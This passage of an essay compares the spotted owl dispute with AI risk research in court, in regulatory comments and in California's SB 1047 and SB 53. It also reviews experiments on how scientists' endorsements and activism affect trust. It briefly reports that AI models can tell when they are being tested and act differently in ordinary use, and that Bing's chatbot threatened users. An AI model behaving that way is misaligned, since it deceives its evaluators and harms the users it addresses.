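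Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. They rated it 0.85 standard deviations lower on how well informed it was and 0.63 lower on impartiality. When Zhang offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, about 23 percent of those who knew of the endorsement asked for one from *Nature*, while 37 percent of Trump supporters in the comparison group did. Biden supporters' trust in the journal rose only slightly, and the endorsement did not noticeably change anyone's opinion of the candidates.

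Trump supporters also lost trust in American scientists generally, including those who had endorsed nobody. Their trust that scientists are informed fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and their trust that scientists are unbiased fell by 0.16. These drops are about a sixth of the existing gap in trust between Trump and Biden supporters. An endorsement by a lesser-known group might have had a smaller effect, because many people see *Nature* as representing science as a whole.

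Zhang's experiment is only a loose guide to the owl dispute, where the main controversy was over scientists' policy advice, not support for a candidate. But a second result may be more relevant. Trust in *Nature* fell two to three times as far among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who had fully expected one. If people reacted to the owl scientists in the same way, those who already saw ecologists as environmentalists would have lost little trust on learning that Lande had worked with the plaintiffs, and those who had thought of ecologists as neutral would have lost more.

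The most recent experiments concern activism, which usually means protests and other direct action. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 491 Americans each read profiles of two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and the other explained research to the public through articles and interviews. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 versus 5.65 out of 7) and slightly more hypocritical, but they agreed about equally with both scientists' messages.

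A second experiment, with 636 people, compared a more extreme activist, recently arrested for trying to block freight trains, with a scientist who taught and did research.

| Rating | Activist | Other scientist | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 5.42 | 6.24 | 1 to 7 |
| Credibility of findings | 6.71 | 8.15 | 0 to 10 |
| Trust in the scientist's field | 5.13 | 5.52 | 1 to 7 |

The damage to the activist's perceived expertise and credibility was moderate, at more than half a standard deviation for each. The damage to the field was smaller, at a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants who considered themselves activists trusted the field about equally after reading either profile, while the others trusted it noticeably less after reading about the arrest. Left-leaning participants reacted less strongly than right-leaning ones.

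Part of the difference in the second experiment may have come from the profile of the comparison scientist, who stays out of protests but also organizes lectures and "openly answers questions" with evidence-based information. A scientist described without that praise might have scored closer to the activist. In the first experiment, the activist admitted seeing no strong divide between research and activism, while the other scientist claimed to be a neutral expert, so participants may have reacted to those statements as well as to the rallies. Each participant also rated both scientists, which probably made the contrast more obvious than it would be in ordinary life.

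Few prominent owl scientists did anything as dramatic as blocking a train. They testified, sat on committees and wrote plans, which is closer to the advocacy that Beall and colleagues tested. The spillover in the second experiment is therefore a poor estimate of the owl dispute's effect on conservation biology. But the experiment does show that one scientist's conduct can affect trust in others, most of all among people who do not share that scientist's politics.

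### Brief profiles and years of litigation

Participants in these experiments spent a few minutes reading about scientists they had never heard of, and most had little to lose from the research. People in the Northwest heard about the owl for years, often from politicians, neighbors and rival experts. Repetition might have deepened their distrust, or they might have got used to the argument and stopped changing their minds. Zhang did not follow up with participants, so it is unclear whether the effect of even a single message lasted days or years.

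The experiments also don't capture the experience of having one's own job or land at stake. Horton and colleagues divide credibility into expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill, which means caring about other people's welfare. They found that conservation scientists wrote a lot about the first two and very little about goodwill. In their example, officials have told ranchers not to clear brush because their pasture is critical habitat for an endangered species. Much of the ranchers' anger comes from believing that the government has violated their property rights, so better evidence about the species would not remove it.

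Many people in timber towns may have felt the same way. A mill worker could accept that a biologist's owl count was correct and still distrust the biologist's plan, because the biologist seemed not to care what happened to the mill. The closed meetings of 1993 probably increased this distrust, and a more accurate estimate of λ would not have resolved the complaints about those meetings.

Measuring how the dispute affected public trust would have required surveys before and after it. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey taken just before and just after a shorter event, the March for Science rallies held across the United States in 2017. Liberals' attitudes toward scientists improved and conservatives' worsened, so an average for the whole population could have hidden both changes.

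To measure how the owl dispute affected trust in scientists, researchers would have needed surveys of the Northwest from before the first lawsuits, but none seem to exist. The regional surveys began only in 1999, more than a decade after the first ruling. Researchers would also have needed a comparison with other regions, because trust in scientists had been falling across the country for decades, most of all among conservatives.

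## AI risk research in court and in rulemaking

Researchers who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) now face some of the same difficulties as the owl biologists. They forecast harm that has not happened yet, companies with a lot of money at stake dispute their forecasts, and judges and officials have to decide how much weight to give the forecasts.

### An expert witness in *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015. He later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. His lawyers hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, to testify about the dangers of AI. OpenAI asked the court to exclude Russell's testimony.

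In the owl cases, judges mostly asked whether an agency had answered the experts. In a jury trial, the judge may let jurors hear an expert only if the expert is qualified and the testimony is relevant and reliable. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied these tests in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026).

Gonzalez Rogers allowed three of Russell's four opinions: that AI is a powerful technology, that it poses substantial risks unless people learn more about controlling it, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks) despite the risks. OpenAI objected that the opinion about incentives relied on Russell's word and an anonymous news article. She replied that Russell had studied AI for nearly fifty years and had also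 cited the enormous private investment in it.

Gonzalez Rogers excluded Russell's opinion that AI's risks could become catastrophic if nobody adequately addressed them. Russell had supported it with other people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt those estimates as his own. She held that an expert may not simply repeat what others have said outside court, and that such unsupported probabilities could unfairly prejudice the jury.

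Russell's own pretrial testimony supports her on the numbers. In December 2025 a lawyer asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he called it very difficult and said he did not know how the economist Daron Acemoglu had arrived at 25 percent. He argued that people would accept a risk of only about 1 in 100 million a year. Over a century that is about one in a million, so a 25 percent risk over the same period would be 250,000 times what people would accept. Russell's argument therefore holds even if the experts' guesses are far too high. But he needs some reason to think they are not wrong by a factor of 250,000, and there are no past cases to check them against.

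The dispute resumed on April 30, 2026, when Russell was due to testify. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared a slide mentioning the risk of catastrophe. Molo argued that the judge had barred only numerical estimates. Her written reasons partly supported him, since they dealt mainly with the probabilities, but she had excluded the whole opinion. She now barred any discussion of catastrophe or extinction, because the case was about an alleged breach of charitable trust. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that she also said a federal court might one day hold a trial on AI's safety risks.

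Russell testified the following Monday. He told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and emotional attachments some people form with chatbots, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He also said the "winner take all" struggle over AI was threatening humanity, which came close to the subject the judge had ruled out.

On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that Musk announced an appeal and that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit. Their verdict therefore doesn't show whether Russell persuaded them.

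### Evidence in comments to federal agencies

Experts can also send evidence directly to regulators. A federal agency that proposes a rule must generally invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 40 AI dockets, the files that agencies open for proposed rules or requests for information. They excluded short comments (most of them from individuals), mass mailings and duplicates, then used a language model to extract the citations from the remaining 2,664 comments.

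The table shows how often each group cited sources compared with businesses, for comments of equal length.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | About 8 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

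A business comment of typical length had about four citations, compared with nearly ten for a university comment of the same length. Tran and colleagues had wondered whether companies were overwhelming regulators with technical information, and these figures suggest they were not doing so through citations. But companies may influence regulators in other ways, such as lobbying, and they may describe useful internal data without citing anything.

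Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, made up 41.9 percent of the citations to research. They are common in computer science, and commenters of every type cited them. Russell Lande's owl paper also became public as a draft, and he changed an important figure before publishing it.

Many commenters cited their own organization's work. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 38 made 54.8 percent of these self-citations. Those 38 included civil society groups, businesses, universities and trade associations. Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other groups in how often they cited their own work.

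They also applied Roger Pielke's terms, calling civil society groups honest brokers because they cited many kinds of sources, and businesses issue advocates because they cited fewer. These labels go beyond the evidence. A group that cites many kinds of sources in support of a single policy is still an issue advocate, and the team did not record which policies each comment favored.

The study also can't show whether the citations changed anything, since many of the dockets have not led to a rule. In earlier work that Tran and colleagues cite, Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the time an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. The owl rulings gave agencies good reason to do that.

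### How much evidence regulation needs

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and computing power, although smaller models might be just as dangerous. He wrote that any California law had to be "based on empirical evidence and science", but also that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. In a California State Senate press release, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

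In a 2024 article, seventeen of the researchers then calling for "evidence-based AI policy" argued that a government should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting a policy that requires a large commitment. The best argument for this is that a rule based on a guess can target the wrong systems, impose costs and make people feel safer than they are. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their book *AI Snake Oil* that there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability of one. Others want regulators to ask how much danger AI adds to that from older technology, such as search engines.

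Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it exploded on its tenth.

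Casper and colleagues mainly propose separating rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is the first kind of rule, and a nutrition label requirement is the second. Weak evidence may justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require disclosure sooner, since disclosure produces evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering large models, assessing their risks and reporting incidents. The distinction also answers part of Newsom's objection to thresholds based on cost and computing power, because a badly set threshold mostly creates extra paperwork if it only determines who has to register.

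Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare calls for more evidence about AI to the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies. The warnings were right in those cases, and a fair comparison would also include warnings that were wrong, such as the forecast for Spain's Egyptian vultures. They also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had undisclosed ties to companies, which is a reason to check the researchers' argument but doesn't refute it.

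The two sides are closer than their language suggests, because the seventeen researchers also favored a registry, testing and incident reports, though they did not say what part regulators should play in them. Several of them then worked on a study that Newsom had requested at the time of the veto, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report counted models, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm. It noted that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great damage. That example shows that a prediction can be good evidence, but it doesn't show that predictions about AI are, because the physics of nuclear weapons is much better understood than the behavior of AI.

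In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which the Office of the Governor of California (2025) described as responsive to that study. The law requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). These are mostly disclosure rules of the kind Casper and colleagues had recommended.

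### Comparing AI with the owl

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two disputes, so the one below is an inference from their separate records.

The Endangered Species Act and the viability rule required agencies to act on the science about the owl. No federal law seems to give forecasts about AI the same force. SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose information, which makes it more like the National Environmental Policy Act. Someone could compare a developer's conduct with its published framework, much as Judge Zilly compared the refusal to list the owl with the experts' opinions. But the rule against arbitrary decisions applies to government agencies, and private companies make most of the important decisions about AI.

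If an agency restricted AI, AI companies would probably be the ones to sue. Uncertainty helped the environmental groups in the owl cases, but the companies could use it to argue that the agency had no good reason for its rule. The agency would still benefit from judges' deference on technical questions if it explained its reasoning.

Owl biologists also had more data on what they were trying to predict. They had watched owls breed and disappear, and had an equation for turning those observations into a population growth rate. AI researchers can measure what a model does in a test. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, but researchers have no accepted equation for turning such a score into the probability of a catastrophe. The two fields differ less when biologists forecast a species' extinction, because those forecasts can have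 enormous margins of error even with decades of counts.

AI tests can mislead, as owl surveys can when spotted owls stay quiet near barred owls. AI models can often tell when they are being tested, and may behave differently in ordinary use. Mark-recapture methods can correct for the owls that surveyors miss, but repeating an AI test may give the same misleading result each time.

Much of the owl's forest was public land, and government employees wrote many of the important documents, which lawyers could use in court. AI companies, by contrast, own their models and the results of their internal tests, so Bommasani and colleagues had to rely partly on the companies' own reports for evidence of growing danger. Casper and colleagues add that lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because plaintiffs could use the documents against them in a lawsuit. SB 53 may help, but regulators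 will still depend on what the companies choose to test for.

Both disputes involved paid experts. The timber industry commissioned Mark Boyce's review of the owl models, and lawyers for Musk, who owned a rival AI company, paid Russell $5,000 an hour. A fee doesn't make testimony wrong, and Russell had been warning about AI for years. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that OpenAI's lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer", although he and Altman had both signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

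A warning from an AI company is harder to interpret than one from a biologist at an agency that sold timber, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors and customers that the product is powerful.

Owl biologists shared a basic field method, banding, so they could analyze many study areas together. AI researchers share fewer methods. In early 2025, OpenAI rated its models' risks as "Medium" in several categories, Anthropic used numbered safety levels, and Google used "critical capability levels", so outsiders could not easily compare the results. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference lead efforts to build agreement among researchers.

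Common methods might help AI risk research less than they helped owl research, because AI changes so quickly. Biologists could combine decades of banding records because a spotted owl in 2010 was much the same animal as one in 1985. An AI developer may replace a model before researchers agree on how to test it. Bommasani and colleagues found that evidence of some AI risks had grown in the three months between their draft and their final report.
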